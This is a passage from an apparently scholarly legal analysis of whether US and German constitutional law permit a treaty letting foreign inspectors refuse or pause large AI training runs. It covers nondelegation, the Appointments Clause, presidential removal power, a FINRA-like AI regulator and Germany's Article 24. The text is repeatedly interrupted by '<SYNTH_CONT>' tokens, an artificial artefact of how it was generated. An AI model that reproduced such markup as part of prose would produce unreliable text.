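McGinnis would let Congress carry out such a delegation only if the president and two thirds of the senators voting had first expressly approved it in a treaty. He argues that the Constitution's original meaning probably requires this whenever an international agent can change Americans' rights and obligations without further approval from elected branches. An ordinary majority might delegate power too readily, because voters find it hard to follow what international bodies do. Requiring two thirds would limit such delegations to cases with large benefits. It would also give other governments, which usually want American participation, a reason to build better checks into the treaty.

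McGinnis's rule would cast doubt on some existing law. He thinks the North American Free Trade Agreement's panels may have been unconstitutional because Congress approved them by ordinary statute. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors search private property, went through the Senate as a treaty.

The Harvard note doubts that voters are so easily confused. Large crowds protested against the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Seattle in 1999, and people do not need to understand an organization's procedures to punish the politicians who gave it power. The note also warns that a special hurdle could stop harmless agreements and weaken American negotiators. McGinnis acknowledges that he cannot prove his model superior in a short essay.

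The draft agreement could satisfy him if it went to the Senate as a treaty and stated plainly that a refusal would bind American companies. This condition would be politically hard to meet, since 34 senators could defeat the treaty. It also concerns only how the United States approves the agreement, so meeting it would not add the grounds for refusal that the draft omits.

### Is a treaty body a private body?

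A separate and stricter rule applies when Congress gives power to someone outside the government. It comes from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), a case about a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". It objected partly because letting large producers regulate their smaller competitors violated due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property.

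Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) summarizes the resulting rule as allowing private bodies to help a federal agency if they remain subordinate to it.

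In *Consumers' Research*, the Court applied the same idea to a nonprofit company that estimates the telecommunications fund's costs. The challengers complained that the FCC approves the company's figures without real review. The Court replied that this did not matter as long as the company's recommendations took effect only after the agency approved them. Because the justices found no real private delegation, they did not decide whether a special rule for such delegations exists, as Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* notes.

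An international organization fits neither category well. It is not a private company, but it would also fail the tests that courts used to classify Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government. The courts asked whether the United States created the body, appoints most of its directors and supervises its budget. The reasoning in *Carter Coal* is a better guide than either label. The Court contrasted coal producers with an official body that people could presume to be disinterested, and the staff of a neutral agency might qualify for that presumption. An inspector employed by the Chinese government has a weaker claim to it, because that government's own companies compete with the applicant. The inspector's position is close to that of the large coal producers.

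Pause orders raise the question of how much enforcement power a body outside the federal government can have, which has divided federal appeals courts in a dispute about horseracing. A private authority enforces national rules on doping and track safety under the FTC's supervision. The Fifth Circuit held that the authority has too much power because it can investigate, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC first. The FTC can reverse a penalty, but usually only after the penalty has taken effect. The Sixth Circuit upheld the scheme, partly because the FTC could make a rule requiring the authority to ask permission first. Both sides' requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026. A pause order that stopped a training run at once, subject to a later American veto, would resemble the arrangement that the Fifth Circuit rejected.

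*Consumers' Research* also suggests a safer design, in which each refusal takes effect only if the Commerce Department approves it. If the department has legal power to withhold approval, a court is unlikely to object that it always agrees. An international body's advice could then decide nearly every case in practice, as long as the statute does not require the department to follow it.

### A ban that depends on someone else's approval

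The government has a cleverer defense of the criminal statute. It would argue that Congress has given away no power, because Congress itself banned all training above 10^22 FLOP and provided that the ban lifts when a certain event occurs, in this case the signature of two inspectors.

Lawyers call a statute of this kind contingent legislation, and the Supreme Court has accepted it since *The Brig Aurora* (1813). Congress had provided that if the president proclaimed that either Britain or France had stopped interfering with American shipping, a lapsed trade ban would revive against the other country unless it also stopped within three months. President James Madison proclaimed that France had stopped, the ban revived against Britain, and officials seized a cargo from Liverpool. The owner argued that Congress had given Madison its power to legislate, but the justices saw no reason why Congress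 could not revive a law conditionally. *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892) extended the idea to a statute under which sugar, coffee and other goods lost their duty-free status if the president found that the exporting country taxed American products unfairly.

These cases show that a foreign government's discretionary act can trigger an American law. France chose whether to stop seizing ships, and coffee-exporting countries chose their own tariffs. An inspector's approval therefore can't be distinguished from the events in these cases just because it is a decision. The more useful distinction is what the foreign government was deciding about. France was deciding how to treat American ships, and Congress then decided how to respond. The inspector would be deciding whether an American company may use its own computers, and Congress would have adopted the answer in advance.

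*Currin v. Wallace* (1939) narrows even that distinction. A federal law let the Secretary of Agriculture impose inspection standards on a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers voting agreed. The growers could vote as they liked, and their vote determined what others in the market had to do. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had made the rule and merely set a condition for its use. Still, the growers voted on a rule that covered everyone in the market, and they could not exempt one warehouse and refuse another.

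Two older cases involved permission for a single project. Chicago banned billboards on residential blocks unless the owners of most of the street frontage consented, and the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in *Thomas Cusack Co. v. City of Chicago* (1917). Seattle allowed a home for the elderly poor in a residential district only if the owners of two thirds of the nearby property consented. The Court struck that down in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), because neighbors with no official duty could refuse selfishly or arbitrarily. It distinguished *Cusack* on the ground that a city could ban billboards outright for the harm they did. Both cases applied the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause to city ordinances, so they would not settle a dispute about an act of Congress. But *Carter Coal* relied on *Roberge*, and the parties would probably argue over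 which of the two cases is closer. The government would say that unapproved training is a danger Congress may forbid altogether, and that approval is a favor. The company would say that a cancer model is more like the home for the elderly.

The executive branch has doubted that Congress can make a law depend on an international body. The Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003 was to take effect only once the president certified that the WTO or the United Nations Security Council had taken steps to support it. President George W. Bush objected that a binding condition like this could unconstitutionally delegate legislative power to international bodies, and he treated the certification as discretionary. The company would certainly cite his view, although it does not bind courts.

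### How United Nations votes change American drug law

Congress has used an international body's decision as a trigger for criminal law for more than fifty years. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with the tightest controls in Schedule I. Normally, officials must review the scientific evidence, make findings and follow a public procedure before they add a drug. Section 811(d)(1) waives the usual findings and procedures if a treaty in force on October 27, 1970 requires control of the drug. The Attorney General then "shall issue an order" placing it in the schedule he considers most appropriate to meet that obligation.

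The main treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. The World Health Organization examines a substance and makes a recommendation, and the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs then decides by simple majority whether to accept it. The decision binds each country once it receives notice, although a government may ask a United Nations council to review the decision. In 2015, the Commission added AH-7921, a synthetic opioid. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which exercises the Attorney General's power, then put the drug in Schedule I, which made unauthorized possession a federal crime. The DEA explained that the statute required it to control the drug.

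The date in the statute does little to limit this power because it fixes the list of treaties but not the decisions the Commission makes under them. The drug law therefore covers new decisions, whereas Congress fixed the ozone treaty's methyl bromide schedule as it stood in 1998, which excluded later changes.

The obvious objection is that a majority of foreign governments can make conduct a crime in the United States against the wishes of the United States. The policy can also be hard to reverse, and critics of delegation use the term "lock-in" for a policy that outlasts its public support. Harry Anslinger, the first head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, saw this as an advantage. In 1967 he urged the Senate to join the convention because treaty obligations would help resist the legalization of marijuana.

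A defender of section 811(d)(1) could argue that Congress adopted the convention's criteria as its own intelligible principle, because it knew of them when it passed the statute. Those criteria require the WHO to find that a new substance is liable to similar abuse and produces similar ill effects to drugs already on the convention's lists, or that it is convertible into such a drug. The Attorney General also keeps some discretion over which domestic schedule to use. The criminal penalties alone are not decisive, because in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court let Congress give the Attorney General power to schedule drugs temporarily.

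None of this fully answers the objection that the agency lacks control over the outside body's decision. Under *Consumers' Research*, a private adviser is acceptable because an agency can reject the advice, but the DEA cannot reject the Commission's decision that a drug needs to be controlled. Judges have given the provision little attention, so its long survival is weak evidence that it is constitutional. Still, Congress has been willing to write such a law, and officials have routinely carried it out.

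### Major questions and foreign affairs

If Congress has been vague, an agency that carries out an agreement also faces the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts presume that Congress does not use ambiguous language to give the executive power over matters of great economic and political significance. In 2022, for example, the Supreme Court refused to read the phrase "best system of emission reduction" as permission to force a national shift away from coal. The doctrine is a way of reading statutes, so Congress can overcome it by granting the power clearly.

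*Learning Resources*, decided in February 2026, raised the question of whether the major questions doctrine also applies to foreign affairs. President Trump had used a 1977 emergency powers law to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country. The Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Six justices agreed on that, but only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine (*The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the statute.

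Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Thomas and Samuel Alito, wrote that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. Congress often grants broad power in that field because it wants the president to have flexibility. Roberts replied that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, whatever its effects abroad. He left open whether the answer might differ for other powers that touch on foreign affairs. Three justices favored a foreign affairs exception, three refused one for tariffs, and three did not need to decide.

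Suppose the treaty is in force and Congress has told the Commerce Department only to "take appropriate measures" to carry it out. The department then forbids the cancer model because the Chinese inspector has refused. The company would invoke the major questions doctrine, since the power to halt large-scale AI training affects an entire industry. *Major Questions About International Agreements* supplies the government's best reply, which is that Congress cannot specify in advance what foreign governments will accept in negotiations, so it has to write more loosely than it would for a domestic program. A court that invalidated the department's rule might also put the United States in breach of the treaty and make the country look unreliable.

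That reply is stronger for a statute about implementing a treaty than for a general emergency law. But a training limit applies to work done entirely within the United States, and Kavanaugh stressed that tariffs do not apply to goods produced there. The president would have even more difficulty relying on the 1977 law itself, because it covers transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and an American company that trains on its own chips may have no such property.

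Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly authorizing the department to enforce inspectors' refusals. But clear wording would also prevent a court from interpreting the statute in a way that avoids the constitutional problem. Thomas believes that Congress cannot delegate core legislative power even when it plainly intends to, so in his view clear wording would not help.

### Changing a threshold and refusing one run

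These tests give different results for two powers in the draft agreement. The drug law is a useful comparison.

| | United Nations drug listing | New training threshold | Refusal of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Everyone | Everyone | One company |
| Stated grounds | Similar abuse and ill effects | Security risk, for immediate changes | None |
| Can the United States block it? | No, though it may seek review | Yes, through the Executive Council | Not if the Chinese inspector refuses |

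The power to set a threshold is easier to defend, even though a threshold looks more like legislation because it applies to everyone and governs future conduct. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 x 10^23 after one year and 1.1 x 10^23 after two to block models of the same ability. The cancer model, which needs 5 x 10^23 FLOP, would require two signatures in the first year and be illegal without a carve-out in the second.

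Congress could put that calculation in the statute by ordering the limit to fall in proportion to measured improvements in training efficiency and letting the Technical Body do the measuring. The body would then be finding a fact, much as the president did when he compared production costs in *J.W. Hampton*. The company could dispute the measurements, but it would struggle to argue that Congress had left the policy to someone else. If the Director-General could instead choose any number that seemed prudent, the statute's constitutionality would depend much more on the American veto. That veto would come late for a company whose training run became illegal overnight, before the Council had met.

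Refusing one run is less like legislation, since it applies an existing limit to a particular project. However, the draft does not tell the inspector when to refuse. A court might infer a standard from the treaty's purpose of preventing premature superintelligence, as American courts often do with loosely worded statutes. But an inspector who gives no reasons need not show that the refusal has anything to do with that purpose. Congress would have trouble giving such an open-ended power even to the Commerce Department. Giving it to the Chinese inspector would be harder to defend, because that inspector may have a commercial motive and has no American superior.

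Congress could narrow the power by recognizing a refusal only if the training code used a technique missing from the approved list, which an expert can check. This limit would move most of the policy choice to the Technical Body, which keeps the list and whose decisions the United States can veto. The delegation would probably meet the intelligible principle test if Congress also stated the list's purpose. The inspector would then be applying American law to an American company, which is ordinarily the executive branch's work, and the company could object that a foreign official has no authority to do it.

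## Whether foreign officials may exercise United States executive power

The company would base its objection to the Chinese inspector on Article II of the Constitution, which covers the president and the people who carry out federal law. It could argue that the inspector holds what amounts to a federal office without a valid appointment, and that refusing to allow a training run is an exercise of executive power, which belongs to the president and the officials he controls. Clearer instructions from Congress would not answer either argument, because both depend on whom the inspector works for.

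### Who is an officer of the United States

Under the Appointments Clause of Article II, the president nominates and, with the Senate's consent, appoints ambassadors, judges and "all other Officers of the United States". Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint "inferior" officers. Nobody else may appoint any officer of the United States. The Framers remembered colonial rule, when, as the Declaration of Independence complained, George III sent "Swarms of Officers to harass our People". They also wanted voters to know whom to blame for a bad appointment.

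According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), the Supreme Court's test is that an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. A position with a fixed term can still be continuing if the next holder takes over the same duties.

The idea of significant authority comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created the Federal Election Commission to police campaign finance, and congressional leaders chose four of its six voting members. The Supreme Court held that a commission chosen this way could gather information and investigate, because Congress could give that work to one of its own committees. The commission could not make rules, decide which candidates qualified for public money, or sue people who broke the law, because only properly appointed officers could do those things.

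*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who take testimony, rule on evidence and issue a first decision in the agency's cases. The SEC could review a judge's decision, but if the SEC declined, the decision became final. The Supreme Court held that the judges were officers even though their decisions were not always final.

Whether an officer is principal or inferior can depend on whether a superior can review the officer's decisions. In *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), the Commerce Secretary had appointed patent judges whose rulings on challenged patents no superior in the executive branch could review. The Supreme Court held that this power was incompatible with their appointment as inferior officers. It solved the problem by letting the head of the patent office review their rulings, though he did not have to review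 every case.

An adviser can also become an officer when Congress gives the advice legal force. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) was about a panel of medical experts that recommends health screenings and other preventive care. As long as doctors could ignore the recommendations, the panel's members were ordinary employees. In 2010, Congress required health insurers to cover some of the recommended services at no cost to patients, which gave the panel significant authority. The Court held that the members were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect.

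### Yoo's case against the chemical weapons inspectors

Scholars had this argument about foreign inspectors in the 1990s, over the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans chemical weapons, and its international staff, the Technical Secretariat, chooses sites and inspects them to check that members comply. A congressional research office estimated that more than 10,000 American sites, many of them privately owned, could be subject to inspection. A member state can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any location in another member's territory, and the convention's executive council can block the demand only by a three-quarters vote.

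In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), John Yoo argues that the treaty's inspection system is constitutionally suspect. He reads *Buckley* to mean that anyone with significant authority to enforce federal law must be an officer. He argues that the inspectors have such authority because they decide where to go, enter private property, question employees, read documents and take samples. Their power comes from federal law, because without the treaty and a statute to carry it out, a factory owner could turn them away. Yet no American official appoints them, directs them or can dismiss them. Yoo concludes that the power is invalid until the inspectors are properly appointed or lose their authority under federal law.

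Yoo's underlying concern is accountability. If federal agents abuse their power to search, voters can punish the president, and Congress can hold hearings or cut the agents' budget. Americans have no such control over the Technical Secretariat, which does not have to give reasons for choosing a site and picks some at random.

Congress was still debating the implementing statute when Yoo wrote. The House bill made it illegal to refuse entry or obstruct an inspection, and it allowed but did not require the government to seek a warrant for a challenge inspection. The Senate had passed a version that required the government to ask for the owner's consent and to obtain an administrative warrant if the owner refused. Yoo thought a statute could solve the problem by separating inspections from the government's power to compel and punish. The Secretariat could sign agreements with individual plants,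 which would give it a contractual right to enter. Yoo acknowledged that these voluntary agreements would not work well for challenge inspections, since the owner of a suspicious site might not sign one. Alternatively, Congress could let inspectors search under federal law but forbid prosecutors to use the inspectors' findings against the owner.

He had offered more practical solutions in earlier testimony to a Senate subcommittee, which the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, printed as *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). American officials could conduct the searches while the international inspectors watched and advised. The president or the Commerce Secretary could also appoint the inspectors as American officers, since the Constitution does not require officers to be citizens. For the choice of sites, a judge could issue a warrant for each inspection,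 or the Commerce Department could review each request. In either case, the American official had to be free to refuse.

Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, supported Yoo but thought these remedies would defeat the treaty's purpose. Other countries could claim the same right to refuse, which would make inspections of little use to the United States. He added that the American people had given the federal government only certain powers, and that the power to transfer these to foreign officials was not among them. That argument is so broad that the trade panels Congress accepted under the North American Free Trade Agreement would probably also be unconstitutional.

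The implementation act that Congress passed in October 1998 met some of Yoo's demands. International inspectors still do the inspecting, but an American authority must approve each inspection, and the government needs a warrant if the owner does not consent. The president may also refuse an inspection that threatens national security. Inspectors have since made routine visits to American chemical plants under these rules, accompanied by American officials.

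The Supreme Court has not ruled on the inspectors' status. Its best-known case on the 1998 act, *Bond v. United States* (2014), concerned a woman who spread toxic chemicals on surfaces a rival would touch. It did not involve inspectors. The long use of inspections shows that the arrangement is workable, but because an American official can refuse them, they are poor evidence that a foreign official may have the final say.

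### The replies to Yoo

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on constitutional law, concluded that the Appointments Clause applies only to people who work for the federal government. In *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996), the Office reasoned that an officer has a permanent place in a chain of command, whereas an outsider may perform a task for the government without holding any office. It relied on *United States v. Germaine* (1879), which held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee, at an official's request, was not an officer. It also relied on *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), which held the same about a merchant whom a customs collector had chosen to help revalue one importer's goods.

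Yoo replied that Congress could then escape the Appointments Clause just by choosing outsiders. It could have given the Federal Election Commission's powers to the campaign group Common Cause, or let the American Bar Association run military trials. This objection is hard to answer, but his treatment of the two old cases is less convincing. He described the surgeon and the merchant as advisers or clerks who had no discretion. According to the Office's memorandum, however, the merchant and a government appraiser jointly made a valuation that was final for both the importer and the government. The cases make more sense if the decisive fact was that both men worked only occasionally, unlike members of a permanent inspectorate.

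The Office of Legal Counsel later moved closer to Yoo's position. When it formally published the 1996 memorandum in 2002, it warned that parts might no longer express its advice adequately. Its *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) defines a federal office as any continuing position with a delegated share of the government's sovereign power. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Office also warned in that opinion that Congress could not hire a contractor to supervise the Justice Department and then claim that no office of Attorney General existed.

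Whether the Clause applies to someone with no legally established federal post was an open question in May 2026. It had come up in lawsuits over Elon Musk's role in cutting federal agencies. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that exercising significant federal power outside an office that Congress created is itself a violation. The D.C. Circuit remarked in 2012 that it would be "anomalous" to exempt powerful positions from the Clause merely because nobody had formally created them, but it did not decide the question.

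Another reply is that the inspectors' authority comes from the treaty, not from American law. This is persuasive for a promise between governments. But as *Medellín* shows, a private company can ignore an international decision until a treaty or statute gives it domestic force, and the duty to obey is then a duty under federal law. A treaty drafter therefore cannot easily make an inspector's refusal binding on the company and also deny that the inspector is using federal authority.

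The government could make a better version of this reply by relying on a 2020 case about Puerto Rico. Congress had created a board to oversee Puerto Rico's finances and let it issue subpoenas and start bankruptcy proceedings for the territory. The Supreme Court held that the board's members were not officers of the United States because their duties were primarily local. The government could similarly argue that the Chinese inspector exercises China's rights under a treaty. But Puerto Rican law backed the board's investigations, and the board acted for Puerto Rico in bankruptcy. A refusal to approve the cancer model, by contrast, would depend on a federal statute and federal prosecutors.

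The government has some historical support because arbitrators and international commissions have long decided matters that affect Americans. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran and transferred their claims to an international tribunal. But an arbitrator chosen for one dispute resembles the merchant in *Auffmordt*, because the job ends with the decision. Arbitrators also mostly decide who owes money for past events. An inspector with permanent power to forbid new projects is closer to a licensing official.

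### Inspecting a data center and refusing a run

Even a court that accepted the chemical inspections could reject the inspector's power over the cancer model. The convention limits a challenge inspection to finding facts about possible violations, and inspectors cannot close a factory. *Buckley* allowed people who were not officers to investigate and gather information. A Chinese inspector would be doing much the same by visiting the data center with the company's consent, reading the training code and reporting any concerns. Without consent, Yoo's objection to forced entry would apply.

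Refusing permission is a greater power because it determines whether the company may train its model at all. It is closer to the Federal Election Commission's power to decide which candidates could receive public money than to its power to investigate, and *Buckley* reserved the funding power for officers.

The government might again argue that Congress itself banned the run and that the inspector's signature only lifts the ban. *Braidwood* makes that argument harder to use here than under the nondelegation doctrine. The medical experts in that case did not enforce anything. Congress had created the insurers' duty, and the experts' recommendations determined what it covered, which was enough to make them officers. The case is not conclusive, because neither side disputed that the experts were officers. The challengers called them principal officers, and the government called them inferior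 ones.

### Applying the officer test to the Chinese inspector

Under a statute that makes it a crime to train without both signatures, the Chinese inspector would almost certainly have significant authority, because no American can overrule a refusal. Whether the position is continuing depends partly on how the treaty's members organize the work. China would probably keep an inspector or a team in place, since companies would regularly propose runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If China instead sent a different expert for each run, the U.S. government could compare each expert to the merchant in *Auffmordt*.

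Making each expert's appointment temporary might not be enough to avoid creating a continuing position. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that court-appointed special prosecutors held continuing positions even though their work was temporary. The court considered whether the position was personal to one individual, whether it was fleeting and whether its duties were more than incidental. A succession of Chinese experts with the same power over every large training run would look like one position with many holders.

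The company's argument is weakest on the requirement that the position be established by law, because Beijing would choose the inspector and pay the salary. The company would answer that an act of Congress defined the inspector's powers over Americans, and that a salary from another government makes the accountability problem worse.

Congress could try Yoo's suggestion and have the president appoint the Chinese inspector as an American officer. The Constitution forbids federal officers to accept an office from a foreign state without Congress's consent, but Congress could give that consent in the same statute. The president's power to remove the inspector is a bigger problem. If the president could dismiss the inspector for refusing a run, the Chinese signature would no longer protect China. If he could not, the arrangement would conflict with the Supreme Court's recent decisions on presidential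 control.

The American inspector would also need a valid appointment. The draft requires the inspector's written approval and does not mention review by a superior. Under *Arthrex*, Congress would have to require Senate confirmation or give someone such as the Commerce Secretary power to overrule the inspector.

Winning the case might not allow the company to start training. If a judge only set aside the Chinese refusal, the company would still lack the second signature that the statute requires, so it would need the judge to strike down that requirement. Courts sometimes remove the unconstitutional part of a statute and leave the rest, as the Supreme Court did with the bar on review in *Arthrex*. A judge might therefore remove the requirement for a Chinese signature and keep the one for an American signature, which the company already has. The government would object that Congress never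 meant to allow large training runs on American approval alone. Companies refused earlier might gain nothing, since the Supreme Court let the Federal Election Commission's past acts stand in *Buckley*.

### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

If a court decided that the Chinese inspector was not an officer, the company would turn to its second argument. The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the president and requires him to make sure that the laws are faithfully executed. Yoo regards these clauses as a separate obstacle to letting outsiders enforce the law. He cites *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that state officials check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. One reason was that Congress could weaken the president by assigning federal work to people he does not control.

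States nevertheless enforce much federal law voluntarily, and some scholars conclude that the president does not need to control everyone who carries it out. Yoo replies that state officials use powers their own states gave them and answer to American voters, neither of which is true of the Chinese inspector.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) considerably strengthens the company's argument. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3, holding that Congress may not limit the grounds for dismissing FTC commissioners in this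 way.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officers help the president do his job, so he must be able to remove those he no longer trusts. Roberts relied heavily on the First Congress, which debated removal in 1789 when it created the first departments and, in his account, concluded that the Constitution already gave the president this power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, found the history much less clear and noted that the Constitution does not mention removal of this kind.

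Roberts identified three of the FTC's activities as executive: making rules with the force of law, deciding cases within the agency, and suing in federal court. He noted that the FTC can require a business to obey its orders or face financial penalties before a case reaches a court. A refusal or pause order that binds the company under threat of prosecution has a similar effect.

*Slaughter* concerned the dismissal of an American official, so it does not directly decide whether a foreign official may exercise executive power. Roberts accepted that bodies created by Congress do not always have executive power, and gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples. But those organizations do not issue orders that outsiders must obey. It would be odd if the president had to have the power to dismiss an FTC commissioner, but Congress could give similar authority to an inspector he did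 not appoint and could not remove.

The government's strongest argument may be that history supports an exception. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court cited the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition" when it upheld protection from dismissal for the bank's governors in *Trump v. Cook*. Lawyers for the treaty could point to the long history of international claims commissions, but that history mostly concerns settling disputes and does not include a foreign official's veto over American research. The Court also gave little weight to recent practice in *Slaughter*. Roberts recalled that Congress had adopted nearly 300 legislative vetoes, most of which let one or both chambers cancel executive decisions, before the Court struck down the practice in 1983.

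A president's agreement to the treaty is not enough either. Yoo quotes a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court said that "[n]either Congress nor the Executive can agree to waive" the protection of the Appointments Clause. A later president who disliked the Chinese inspector's decisions could withdraw from the treaty, subject to its terms, but could not reverse a single refusal while the United States remained a member.

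### The Director-General

The Director-General of the draft's technical body poses a different problem because the United States has some control over the position. The president cannot appoint or dismiss the Director-General without China's agreement, because the Executive Council acts by consensus, but the United States can veto the technical body's decisions.

The government would compare this veto to the health secretary's power over the medical experts in *Braidwood*. But the secretary could also dismiss the experts at will, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether the power to block their recommendations would have been enough by itself. He could block a recommendation before it took effect, whereas a pause order might stop the company's run for days before the United States used its veto. The treaty could delay every order until the United States had time to object, but this would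 defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

The veto also does not help when the Director-General declines to act. If the Director-General refuses a carve-out for the larger run of 3 x 10^24 FLOP, the United States has nothing to veto and cannot grant the carve-out alone. The government could again cite *Braidwood*, which held that a supervisor need not be able to force an inferior officer to take a particular decision. The company would reply that insurers had no duty to cover a service if the experts did not recommend it, whereas the run is illegal unless the Director-General approves it.

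A complete veto would not solve the problem of appointment. Supervision can turn a principal officer into an inferior one, but the president, a court or a department head must still appoint inferior officers, and a council shared with China is none of these. The Director-General could avoid the Appointments Clause by giving advice that has no legal effect until an American official adopts it, as the medical experts did before 2010, but licensing would then be by national approval.

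The power to change training thresholds is harder to defend here than under the nondelegation doctrine. A new threshold is a rule that everyone must follow, and *Buckley* reserved rulemaking for officers of the United States. A statutory formula for lowering the threshold would help the treaty's supporters here too, because measuring training efficiency leaves little room for judgment. It is unclear whether courts would treat even a final decision of that kind as significant authority.

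### A securities regulator as a model for AI

A dispute within the United States raises some of the same questions, although it doesn't involve foreign inspectors. In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were among those who supported regulating the most advanced AI through a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that oversees securities brokers. AI companies would have to join and pay for the body, which would examine their models before release and monitor them afterwards. In one supporter's version, it would enforce its own rules, and a federal agency could direct or veto its actions. A company could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

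In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) objects that FINRA violates the Appointments Clause. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market advocacy group that made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. He argues that FINRA writes rules, examines brokers and enforces federal securities law, although none of its staff has been validly appointed as an officer. In his view, an AI regulator built the same way would also be unconstitutional.

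Morgan notes that the SEC can approve, change or veto FINRA's rules, but he does not explain why this control is insufficient. He could best answer that inferior officers also have supervisors and still need a proper appointment. FINRA's defenders would say that the SEC makes the legally binding decision, so FINRA only assists it. That defense is more convincing for rules that the SEC approves in advance than for penalties that take effect before the SEC reviews them, a problem that also arises in the horseracing cases.

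If Morgan is right, an international body with similar powers would fail for the same reason. If courts uphold FINRA because the SEC can overrule it, the treaty would need an American official who could overrule the Chinese inspector, and the draft does not provide one.

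## What the German Basic Law allows to be transferred

The American company has to argue largely by inference, because the United States Constitution does not mention transferring governmental power to an international body. Germany's Basic Law expressly permits it, so a German company that an inspector has refused cannot argue that all such transfers are unconstitutional. It has to show that parliament made the transfer in the wrong way or transferred more power than the constitution allows.

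Article 24(1) of the Basic Law states, "The Federation may by a law transfer sovereign powers to international organizations." Vranes, in *German Constitutional Foundations of, and Limitations to, EU Integration* (2013), explains that Germans saw this openness after the Second World War as a way to return their country to the international order. Lawyers commonly use "sovereign powers" to mean the state's authority to regulate legal relationships through legislation, administration and court decisions. Licensing training runs is administration, so it is the kind of power Germany can transfer.

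The word "transfer" is slightly misleading. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote in its *Order of 29 May 1974* that the word "cannot be taken literally". Germany opens its legal order so that decisions from another source apply directly inside the country, and it stops claiming to be the only source of public authority there, but it does not give up the power outright.

### Direct consequences for people in Germany

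The fullest recent definition of a transfer of sovereign powers is in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 October 2022* (2022). A transfer takes place when an international institution may take "measures with direct consequences for those subject to the law in Germany". Ordinarily, this means that the institution can create rights and duties for residents without any action by a German legislature, authority or court. The case concerned the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a fund that lends to euro countries in financial trouble. Six members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the German parliament, complained that parliament had approved changes to the fund without following the rules for a transfer of sovereign powers. The judges dismissed the complaint because the six had not shown that any such powers were at stake.

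Two of the ESM's powers show how the definition works. A country that borrows from the fund agrees to carry out reforms, which may later restrict people's rights. The Federal Constitutional Court did not consider this a transfer, because the borrowing country must implement the conditions through its own laws. For a time, the fund could also put money directly into a struggling bank and agree conditions with it. The judges thought this could be an exercise of sovereign power, since it directly affected a private company's legal position.

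Under the ordinary definition, Germany transfers power when the company itself must obey an inspector's refusal. A refusal that binds only the German government, as a loan condition would, is not a transfer, so parliament needs to pass only the statute that any treaty of this importance requires.

A harder case is a German statute that obliges a ministry to deny a license whenever an inspector refuses. The judges left open whether an institution also holds sovereign powers if its acts have only practical effects on people, but they listed several reasons for thinking so. One was that German law already treats some official information as an interference with basic rights if its effects are as immediate and severe as those of an order. A refusal that the ministry must follow has effects of that kind, so the government could not safely assume that having the ministry issue the denial avoids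 Article 24.

### The missile decision

An older case also suggests that a transfer need not involve orders to anyone. In November 1983, the Green party's group in the Bundestag went to the Federal Constitutional Court to challenge the government's agreement to let the United States station Pershing II and cruise missiles in West Germany. The Greens argued that this required a new statute. Under NATO's arrangements, the American president would decide whether to use the missiles, and West Germany had no veto. He was supposed to consult the allies first and give particular weight to the views of countries from which he might launch them, but he could skip this step in an emergency such as a surprise attack.

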